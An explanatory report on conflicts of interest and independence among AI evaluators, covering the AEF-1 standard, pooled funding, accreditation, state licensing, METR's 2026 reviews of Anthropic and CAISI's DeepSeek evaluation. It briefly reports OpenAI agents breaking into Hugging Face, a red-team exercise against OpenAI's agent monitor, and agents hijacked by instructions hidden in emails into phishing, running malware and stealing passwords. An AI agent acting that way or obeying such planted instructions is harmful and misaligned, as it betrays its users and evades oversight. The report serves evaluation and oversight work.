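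Bak-Coleman cites the researcher Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks, is listed as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the model. Bak-Coleman also cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment, although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company.

The standard partly addresses Bak-Coleman's objection. Its section on conflicts requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", which is broad enough to include a job offer. Disclosure also worked to some extent in the METR case, since his source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures. But he is right that the specific question missed the talks, and an evaluator in a hurry will probably answer only the questions on the form.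 An easy fix would be to add "or in the past four years, or in discussions about future work".

AEF-1's wording also supports Bak-Coleman's complaint about competitors. It requires that the system provider, the company whose system is being tested, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". That requirement would not stop Anthropic from controlling an evaluator that tests OpenAI's models. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, another clause requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's equity stake, but the competitor could keep its control after the disclosure.

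Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

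Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was already public when OpenAI chose Goodfire, so OpenAI was presumably not very worried about it, though a reader might worry more. If Goodfire reported a serious problem at OpenAI, a sceptic could say that Anthropic, as a Goodfire shareholder, stood to gain. If Goodfire reported no problems, Anthropic's stake would make the report more convincing, but Goodfire's wish to keep working with OpenAI would make it less so. Under the cardiology guidelines that Bak-Coleman cites as a better model, an expert with a tie to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

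The Forum's September letter goes further than AEF-1 here, because its condition on owning or governing an evaluator applies to any frontier AI company, not only the one under evaluation. The condition would prevent a rival of that company from taking control of the evaluator. It may not settle the Goodfire case, because it is unclear whether a minority investment like Anthropic's counts as owning.

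Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 has a "soft spot" for family, friends and colleagues. The standard does count direct equity that belongs to a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant. This is close to the definition of "immediate family" in US audit rules, which suggests that AEF-1 draws on the rules of at least one other profession. But the audit rules also cover a wider group of close relatives, including siblings, who can disqualify an auditor if they hold a senior financial role at the company or own a large part of it. Andy gave his shares to his sister, so AEF-1's rule on family equity would not cover them, though the audit rules probably would.

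Bak-Coleman's two remaining complaints are that AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed and that it cannot deal with a developer's power to withhold future access. A longer checklist could fix the first, for example by requiring an evaluator to ask its ten largest donors whether they hold shares in any company it evaluates and to publish the answers. Developers control access, so no checklist for evaluators could fix the second. The September letter asks developers not to retaliate, but a company can invite a different evaluator next time without giving a reason.

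### The small pool of experts

The usual reply to such criticism is that few people can do the work and most of them have had ties to the industry. Critics accept the premise. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) say that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, but they treat this as a problem to solve. They quote other researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees, along with similar schools of thought about AI risk, and who feared an intellectual monoculture.

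Rules against holding shares make the shortage of evaluators worse. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that people who leave an AI company often cannot sell their equity for some time. A rule that shareholders must recuse themselves therefore excludes some people who left recently, even if they want to sell.

The shortage is a good argument against banning everyone who has ever worked for a developer, but not against requiring disclosure, which excludes nobody. It also doesn't justify giving someone with a pending job offer the final say over a report, since that person could explain the technology to colleagues who then write the conclusions. The cardiologists' rule, which allows discussion but not voting, would fit this situation well.

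The Forum's September letter had already partly answered this criticism. The signatories described AEF-1 as one example of the conditions they wanted and said it was already in early use, but conceded that "far more work will be necessary" before embedded evaluation is effective. They also asked developers to bring in several evaluators with different viewpoints and let those evaluators say publicly where they disagree. This could reduce the danger of a monoculture if developers invite evaluators who actually hold different views.

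### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to stop paying their evaluators directly. They propose that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to rotate off a company after a set period.

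With five companies, such a fund would have up to $250 million. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in their partnership. So a developer could pay its share into the common fund and still spend far more on an evaluator of its choice. That evaluator's reports would probably be longer and get more attention.

Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. Kalkar and colleagues would bar companies and evaluators from governing the fund and make payment compulsory by law. They would also set aside a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. This reserve is the closest any of these proposals comes to the unannounced checks that accompanied pooled pay in Gujarat.

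Some of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues offer are more useful than others. US public companies pay a compulsory fee to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, but they still pay their auditors directly. Drug companies pay fees that support the government's review of new medicines, and a public agency makes the decision. Meta set up a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about deleted posts, with an initial $130 million over six years. The trust separates Meta from the board's members, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding.

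The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, comes closest to keeping funders from influencing findings. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, while separate committees choose the research and review the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Under such an arrangement, an AI evaluator's next payment would depend less on its findings. The arrangement would not address conflicts arising from an evaluator's old job, a spouse's shares or strong beliefs about AI. Developers would also still control access to their systems unless the law took that control away.

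### Cooling-off periods and accreditation

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving from a developer to an auditor or from an auditor to a developer. The wait after auditing is probably more valuable, because it removes the prospect of a job with the developer while the evaluator is writing the report. It also disrupts the field less, since the evaluator can keep evaluating during the wait.

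A wait before auditing has a bigger drawback, because a former employee's knowledge of a company's systems is a large part of their value and may go out of date in a year. A one-year wait would keep Maya off the assessment, while a *PNAS*-style rule would let her work on it and disclose her past to readers. A compromise would be to apply the wait only to people who lead an assessment or approve its conclusions.

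Brundage and colleagues also propose a program to accredit auditors, with different grades and specialties, and a nonprofit to oversee it. Government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal includes common contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Some of Brundage's coauthors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which might apply for accreditation. The grades and specialties would determine who gets the work, so these employers could benefit from how they are set, though that is no reason to reject the idea.

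Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, has a clearer commercial interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the White House accord has a serious gap because it calls for outside auditors or evaluators without specifying who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation.

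Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. A rule that favoured accredited firms would send it business and could shut out research groups that have no accreditation but know more about dangerous capabilities. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary, and the article describes the accord's gap accurately, regardless of who would gain from closing it. Desai also says that a firm deserves scrutiny when it evaluates safety controls it helped a developer design, and a rule based on this example would cost firms like Schellman money. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid firms from doing both, as US law forbids auditors from providing many services they used to sell to the companies they audit.

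The article also praises a joint offering from the American accountants' professional body and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies AI agents. The company's co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, sits on METR's board, according to Bak-Coleman, and signed the Forum's letter. So there is some overlap between the people who sell certificates and the people who run nonprofit evaluators.

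Accreditation is better at showing that an evaluator is competent than that it is neutral. Arthur Andersen was a licensed firm when it approved Enron's accounts. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that accrediting bodies slip simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which are tests. This could test both competence and neutrality. An accreditor could present the same evidence under different developers' names to learn whether the evaluator was harder on some than on others. At present, neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist.

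### Licensing by governments

Several American states have begun to approve evaluators, and Congress has considered doing the same. This table follows Kalkar and colleagues' account of the situation in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Evaluation of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | State Government Operations Agency | Voluntary |
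| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | State consumer protection department | Voluntary pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | No agency named | Yearly from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Bill, December 2025 | State attorney general | Voluntary |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | CAISI | Twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Commerce Department | Twice a year |

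So far, states have either approved evaluators or required evaluations, but not both. California will designate evaluators that show expertise, independence and documented methods, and a second law creates a register of AI auditors, but no developer has to hire one. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that the governor also asked a group of experts whether to require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers. Illinois requires audits but has no list of approved auditors. Its law says auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the law as saying that the developer must "annually retain a third party", so the developer chooses and hires its own auditor. What financial independence means in that arrangement will depend on how officials and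 courts interpret the law.

Ohio's bill has the strictest test of independence. Evaluators would have to be independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and the attorney general could revoke it if they stopped being independent. Depending on how officials interpreted this test, it could exclude an evaluator that relies on free tokens from AI developers, and perhaps one whose donors own shares in those developers.

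Under all of these measures, officials would approve evaluators or set conditions for them, but Kalkar and colleagues do not describe any in which officials would assign a particular evaluator to a particular developer. Developers could therefore still shop around for a favourable evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the real risk. Licensing the agencies would not have helped, because the government had already designated them, which is much like licensing them.

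If the government assigned evaluators, developers could not choose their own, but the choice would pass to officials who may have their own views about which evaluators are sound. Kalkar and colleagues suggest putting the approving body outside the government, where changes of administration and budget cuts would affect it less. Their example is ABET, a nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees through expert review, published criteria and a formal appeals process.

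## The dispute over METR and Anthropic in 2026

While legislators argued over who should approve evaluators, METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. It published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Critics complained that METR was too close to Anthropic, that it had no power over the company, and that outsiders could not check its evidence. Any one of these complaints could be true even if the others were false, though people often treat them as one.

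METR itself disclosed many of the facts that critics used against it, so outsiders know more about this case than about most disputes over evaluators. But much of the record is METR's own account.

### The review of Anthropic's February report

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable model were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). One worry about automated R&D is that a company using AI to help build its next AI could produce dangerous models faster than anyone can make them safe. Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material. In its review, published on 8 May, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case.

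Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and said it had found in its own research that well-calibrated replies to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which mattered in such a small survey because the missing person might have been the only one to say yes. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

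METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but that its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field had since supported that conclusion. Someone who suspected METR of favouring Anthropic should therefore have found its criticism more persuasive than its agreement.

Anthropic accepted METR's criticism to a modest extent. METR expected the company to revise the public version of its report, and published two reviews, one of the report it first received and one that anticipated the changes. It recommended reading the original review. That was sensible, because if a developer can correct its report before anyone sees the criticism, it gets a better review and outsiders never learn about the original faults.

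The revision did not make the report much easier to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress, and the staff survey, which it only summarized. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the rest private.

### Four developers in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic and three other developers, also came out in May. METR did the assessment between 16 February and 16 March. The companies let it read their internal models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

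METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence it could disclose in the public report, but they had no editorial control over that report. METR also said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

That statement partly makes up for the missing evidence, because readers still learn whether the evidence they can't see mattered. But it only helps readers who trust METR's word on this. METR had an incentive to stay on good terms with all four companies, since none of them had to take part again.

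### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR carried out what it calls a "brief independent investigation" of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. On 28 July it also published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer after such incidents and the access they might need. Readers could use the list to judge METR's own work. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate on 30 September.

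The objection to this investigation was that one of its lead investigators was married to Paul Christiano. METR replied that Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation only after the investigation had ended.

If so, the investigator's husband did not hold the seat while she was examining OpenAI's agents. The answer leaves open whether he and the foundation were already discussing the seat, a weakness Bak-Coleman also found in AEF-1's question about jobs. METR could have removed most of the doubt by saying when his discussions with the foundation began.

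If they began early, outsiders would have a reason to want someone else to check the investigator's work, though the timing would not show that the investigator went easy on OpenAI. Such a check is difficult because the evidence belongs to OpenAI.

### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei gave METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wanted at every leading developer. These evaluators would check that the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). He compared this to banking, where regulatory supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

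Within days, Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered "No". Gyges begins with METR's personal ties. METR has written that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges also points to Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky used to run Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder that supported the organization from which METR split off in 2023.

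Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is plausible but not certain, because friendships and shared offices would fall under the audit rules' general test of what a reasonable investor would think. The result would depend on which evaluators have which friends at Anthropic. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be a good way to find out.

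The next objection is that METR is small compared with Anthropic. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR can afford to grow, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, but it has to recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

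Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's staff know it. An evaluator with a thousand employees and no friends at Anthropic would have the same problem. The objection is strong against Amodei's comparison with banking but weaker against METR, which describes its job as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of AI. That job requires access and permission to publish, but not the power to give orders.

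Gyges goes further and calls the comparison with a banking regulator a malicious lie intended to sabotage regulation. The objections don't prove that, because Amodei might sincerely have overestimated what an evaluator can do without legal powers.

Doubts in Washington were narrower and concerned the safety groups' closeness to the leading companies. A former Trump adviser had proposed an outsider, John Carmack. He would have fewer friends in the field than METR's staff, but Anthropic could dismiss him just as easily.

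### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

Anthropic explained its approach on 15 October, when it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic wrote that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators this material and have them share evidence and conclusions with the public. It said it wanted evaluators to know as much about a company's systems as the company does, although the public would still know less than the evaluators.

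Anthropic also said that evaluators should be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not fit this description well, because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. METR comes closer to meeting the financial condition but still depends on Anthropic for access.

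Journalists emphasized different parts of METR's terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized that METR could publish its conclusions without a veto, and the headline said Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasized that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that cannot block a report may still be able to remove the reasons for the report's conclusions.

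EconoTimes also cited Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Repeatable tests would reduce the need for trust, but they are easier to design for a released model than for events inside a company.

On 20 October METR published another review, this one under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. After feedback from the company, the reviewers made minor changes, including improvements to their methods, but did not change any conclusion.

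Reviewers who know about a veto may write a milder draft even if the veto is never used. The reviewers' statement covers only changes made after Anthropic saw the text. The best evidence against such an effect would be a harsh review under the same terms. METR had already published a harsh review of the automated-R&D section in May, though its contract for that review may have differed.

### The November estimate

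METR published its most important finding about Anthropic on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff had studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use.

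That is about half a year of work for one person. Gyges was right that METR could not monitor all of Anthropic with such a team, but the effort was reasonable for one question because Anthropic had already collected most of the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

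The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI models into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the data might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

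METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause.

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported the finding to a much larger audience in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They wrote that METR's researchers had disagreed among themselves and listed several ways the estimate might be too high. They left out the range from 1.3 to 3, so a reader would know the figure was uncertain but not how uncertain.

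### What Anthropic had told the public

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had said about automated R&D in its August Risk Report. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but estimated the speed-up at less than twofold. This at least addressed the possibility of a partial speed-up, which METR had found missing from the February report.

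METR had also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

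The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. A company just below such a threshold has an obvious reason to say it has not crossed it.

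In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then, and it said publicly that the August report, on the whole, understated the speed-up. METR could make this criticism only because it had access to information that was not in the public report.

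### How redaction affects belief

As a condition of METR's access, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely.

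METR also had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld evidence included key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

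The four publications whose terms METR described give an odd pattern.

| METR publication | Anthropic's rights | What readers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Approve use of its non-public evidence | Nothing else important, except where noted |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing redacted |
| Automated R&D review, 5 November | Redact non-public information | Important redactions, which METR described |
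| Research speed assessment, 5 November | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review but did not use that power, probably because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and had few secrets to reveal. The November team, by contrast, saw detailed data about how the company trains its models. Better access gives an evaluator more to say, but it also gives the developer more to remove, so access is a poor guide to how much of the evaluator's reasoning outsiders will be able to check.

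An example shows which readers redaction affects most. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's progress has doubled. A sound evaluator would report doubling in 80% of the cases where it had happened and 10% of the cases where it hadn't. If the evaluator reports doubling, a reader who fully trusts it should raise the estimate from 30% to 77%.

Another reader thinks there is a 25% chance that the evaluator would have reported doubling whatever the data showed. The report raises this reader's estimate only to 53%. If the evaluator published its data and experts whom the reader trusts confirmed that its interpretation was sound, this estimate could also rise to 77%. Redaction prevents that check, which leaves the suspicious reader's estimate 24 percentage points lower and doesn't affect the trusting reader's. Published evidence can partly make up for doubts about an evaluator's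 neutrality, so redaction matters most to readers who have those doubts.

Even a completely honest evaluator could have misread the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. An outside expert with access to the evidence might have weighed it differently.

METR's published conclusions contradicted Anthropic's public report, which gives readers less reason to suspect that Anthropic redacted whatever embarrassed it. If Anthropic had wanted to hide the speed-up, it would have redacted the headline figure first, provided the contract allowed it. It is harder to rule out that the redacted forecasts were more alarming than anything METR could publish.

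### Who accepted the estimate

Cotra accepted it at once, writing on 6 November that it was the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. She knows the people who did the work, which gives her a reason to trust them that most readers lack. Her confidence would be weak evidence to someone who doubts METR's independence.

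Her argument also shows how much can depend on a redacted finding. AI progress comes partly from better research and partly from more computing power, so she reasons that research would have to advance perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress on its own. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so in her simple model their labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. She then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and settles on about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

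The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. Applying the same model, with her original figure of 2.5 to 3 for a doubling, to the two ends of METR's range gives very different results. If overall progress had sped up by only 1.3 times, labour would have had to speed up by 2.1 to 2.6 times, before any allowance for harder ideas. If progress had sped up by 3 times, labour would have had to speed up by 16 to 25 times. The part that Anthropic removed contains most of the evidence that might show which is closer to the truth, and most of METR's reasons for thinking that AI was the main cause.

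Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also accepted the estimate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.) He said it was roughly what he had expected and had changed his views only slightly. By Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning, his agreement is only limited evidence of METR's accuracy. He would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them. He also took METR to be implying that the hidden case was stronger than the published one, as a sympathetic reader would.

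The Associated Press called METR an independent monitoring group in the opening sentence of its article, less than two months after Gyges denied that METR was meaningfully independent. Chan and Huamani explained METR's funding only later in the article, so most readers would have first seen the finding attributed to an independent group.

Brinsa was less satisfied, complaining that the public had received a conclusion without the evidence for it, and that Anthropic had told the public less than it told METR. Neither point is a reason to think the estimate is wrong. Bot Mutiny also warned that readers could not check the central conclusion, but did not accuse METR of favouring anyone.

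Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked. But according to Cotra, it told investors in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. In August it had said that it was below two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by July, and Cotra personally thought that it had crossed the policy's threshold by November. Anthropic had moved towards METR's position without adopting it. METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic had the same data and could have changed its mind on its own.

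### Bias, power and evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Bak-Coleman appears to have used this case against AEF-1's checklist. METR also acknowledged that criticizing a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. The job offer and the possible effect on access are both reasons to expect METR to be lenient with Anthropic.

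The estimate does not look lenient toward Anthropic, since METR contradicted the company's public report and drew attention to redactions it could have played down. Someone who agrees with Gyges that METR is too close to Anthropic should therefore find the estimate more convincing than a reassuring one, because it goes against the bias they suspect.

Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors might have liked to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. Readers who suspect that METR's donors want alarming results would also not be surprised by the finding. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which, if true, suggests that they did not set out to find one.

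The complaint about power is better supported. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so we can't tell whether Anthropic disliked where the check was heading or had a more mundane reason. METR told the public that the check had been dropped, but it could not insist on finishing it, as a bank supervisor could have.

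Developers sometimes act on findings from evaluators who cannot compel them. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. Patching a monitor is a small sacrifice for a company compared with slowing its research, which METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress might warrant.

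The complaints need different remedies. An evaluator with no friends at Anthropic would look more neutral but would still have to accept the redactions. A legal right of entry would have protected the computing check but would not have addressed the complaints about Constellation or the job offer. Publishing all the evidence would let outsiders look for bias themselves, but Anthropic has said it worries, reasonably, that a detailed account of how it speeds up its research could help its rivals do the same.

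A second evaluator could test METR's judgement without publishing anything confidential. Anthropic already works with the nonprofit SecureBio and with Accenture. It could give another team the evidence METR saw and ask for a separate estimate before sharing METR's. Agreement would be most convincing if the second team didn't share funders or friends with METR and wasn't paid by Anthropic. Those conditions exclude Accenture and, because the field is small, may exclude most other evaluators.

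Mowshowitz prefers a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the redacted evidence and, by treating it as confidential, keep it from Anthropic's competitors. This would help them write a law, but everyone else would have to rely on what politicians said about the evidence, and many Americans trust neither party to handle AI.

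## Government evaluators and the charge of political bias

Government evaluators avoid one of the problems that METR and Accenture face, because their money comes from taxpayers rather than developers or donors. In an early account of its work, the UK's AI Security Institute argued that outside evaluators, including governments, would often have legitimacy because they had no conflicts of interest, even "in choosing which risks to evaluate for". But governments also have industries to promote and foreign rivals to worry about. Both interests were relevant in September 2025, when the US center, CAISI, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

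### What CAISI tested and found

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own computers. Customers can use the other three only through a hosted service. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including public ones and private ones it had built with academics and other federal agencies.

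The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads. On average, agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

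CAISI found that one American model, identified as GPT-5-mini in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek on average. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explained that DeepSeek's list prices were low, but it lost that advantage once CAISI counted everything needed to finish a task, including retries.

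The most political finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such claims in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Its rate was therefore about twice theirs in English and four to six times theirs in Chinese.

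### How the department presented the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's own report included caveats that the press release left out. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates DeepSeek Lags* quoted the report's disclaimers that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that the measurements had known limitations.

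The report was welcome in Washington. Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, told Axios he hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said it confirmed long-standing warnings and called the spread of Chinese models "Huawei on steroids", after the Chinese telecoms company. Both men seem to have held these views already, so their approval is weak evidence that the report persuaded anyone.

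Some developers who use open models were furious. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford discloses that he makes "uncensored" open models such as Dolphin. He has a stake in the argument too, since a test that rewards a model for refusing requests will tend to make his products look bad.

### The objections about method

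Hartford's main complaint was that NIST had conflated using DeepSeek's app, which sends prompts to servers in China, with running the downloaded model, which sends nothing. He is right about this, and also that CAISI presented no evidence of spyware or backdoors. But the hijacking result doesn't depend on where the model runs. A malicious email could still cause a company's locally run assistant to forward staff passwords to a criminal. TechRepublic noted that the censorship also persisted in locally run models.

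The jailbreaking result matters less when a model is run locally because, as CAISI said in a later report, whoever hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether. This applies to gpt-oss as well as DeepSeek, so a capable criminal gains little from DeepSeek's weaker safeguards. A business that offers the model to customers may still care that they are weaker.

Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. CAISI found that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any of the DeepSeek models. This undermines his suggestion that open models in general are vulnerable to hijacking, though one model is a small sample, and he also wanted to see Llama, Mistral and Falcon. The press release made the problem worse by comparing DeepSeek's hijacking rate only with that of American frontier models,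 which are closed. The comparison with gpt-oss would have been more useful to someone who needs a model to run in-house.

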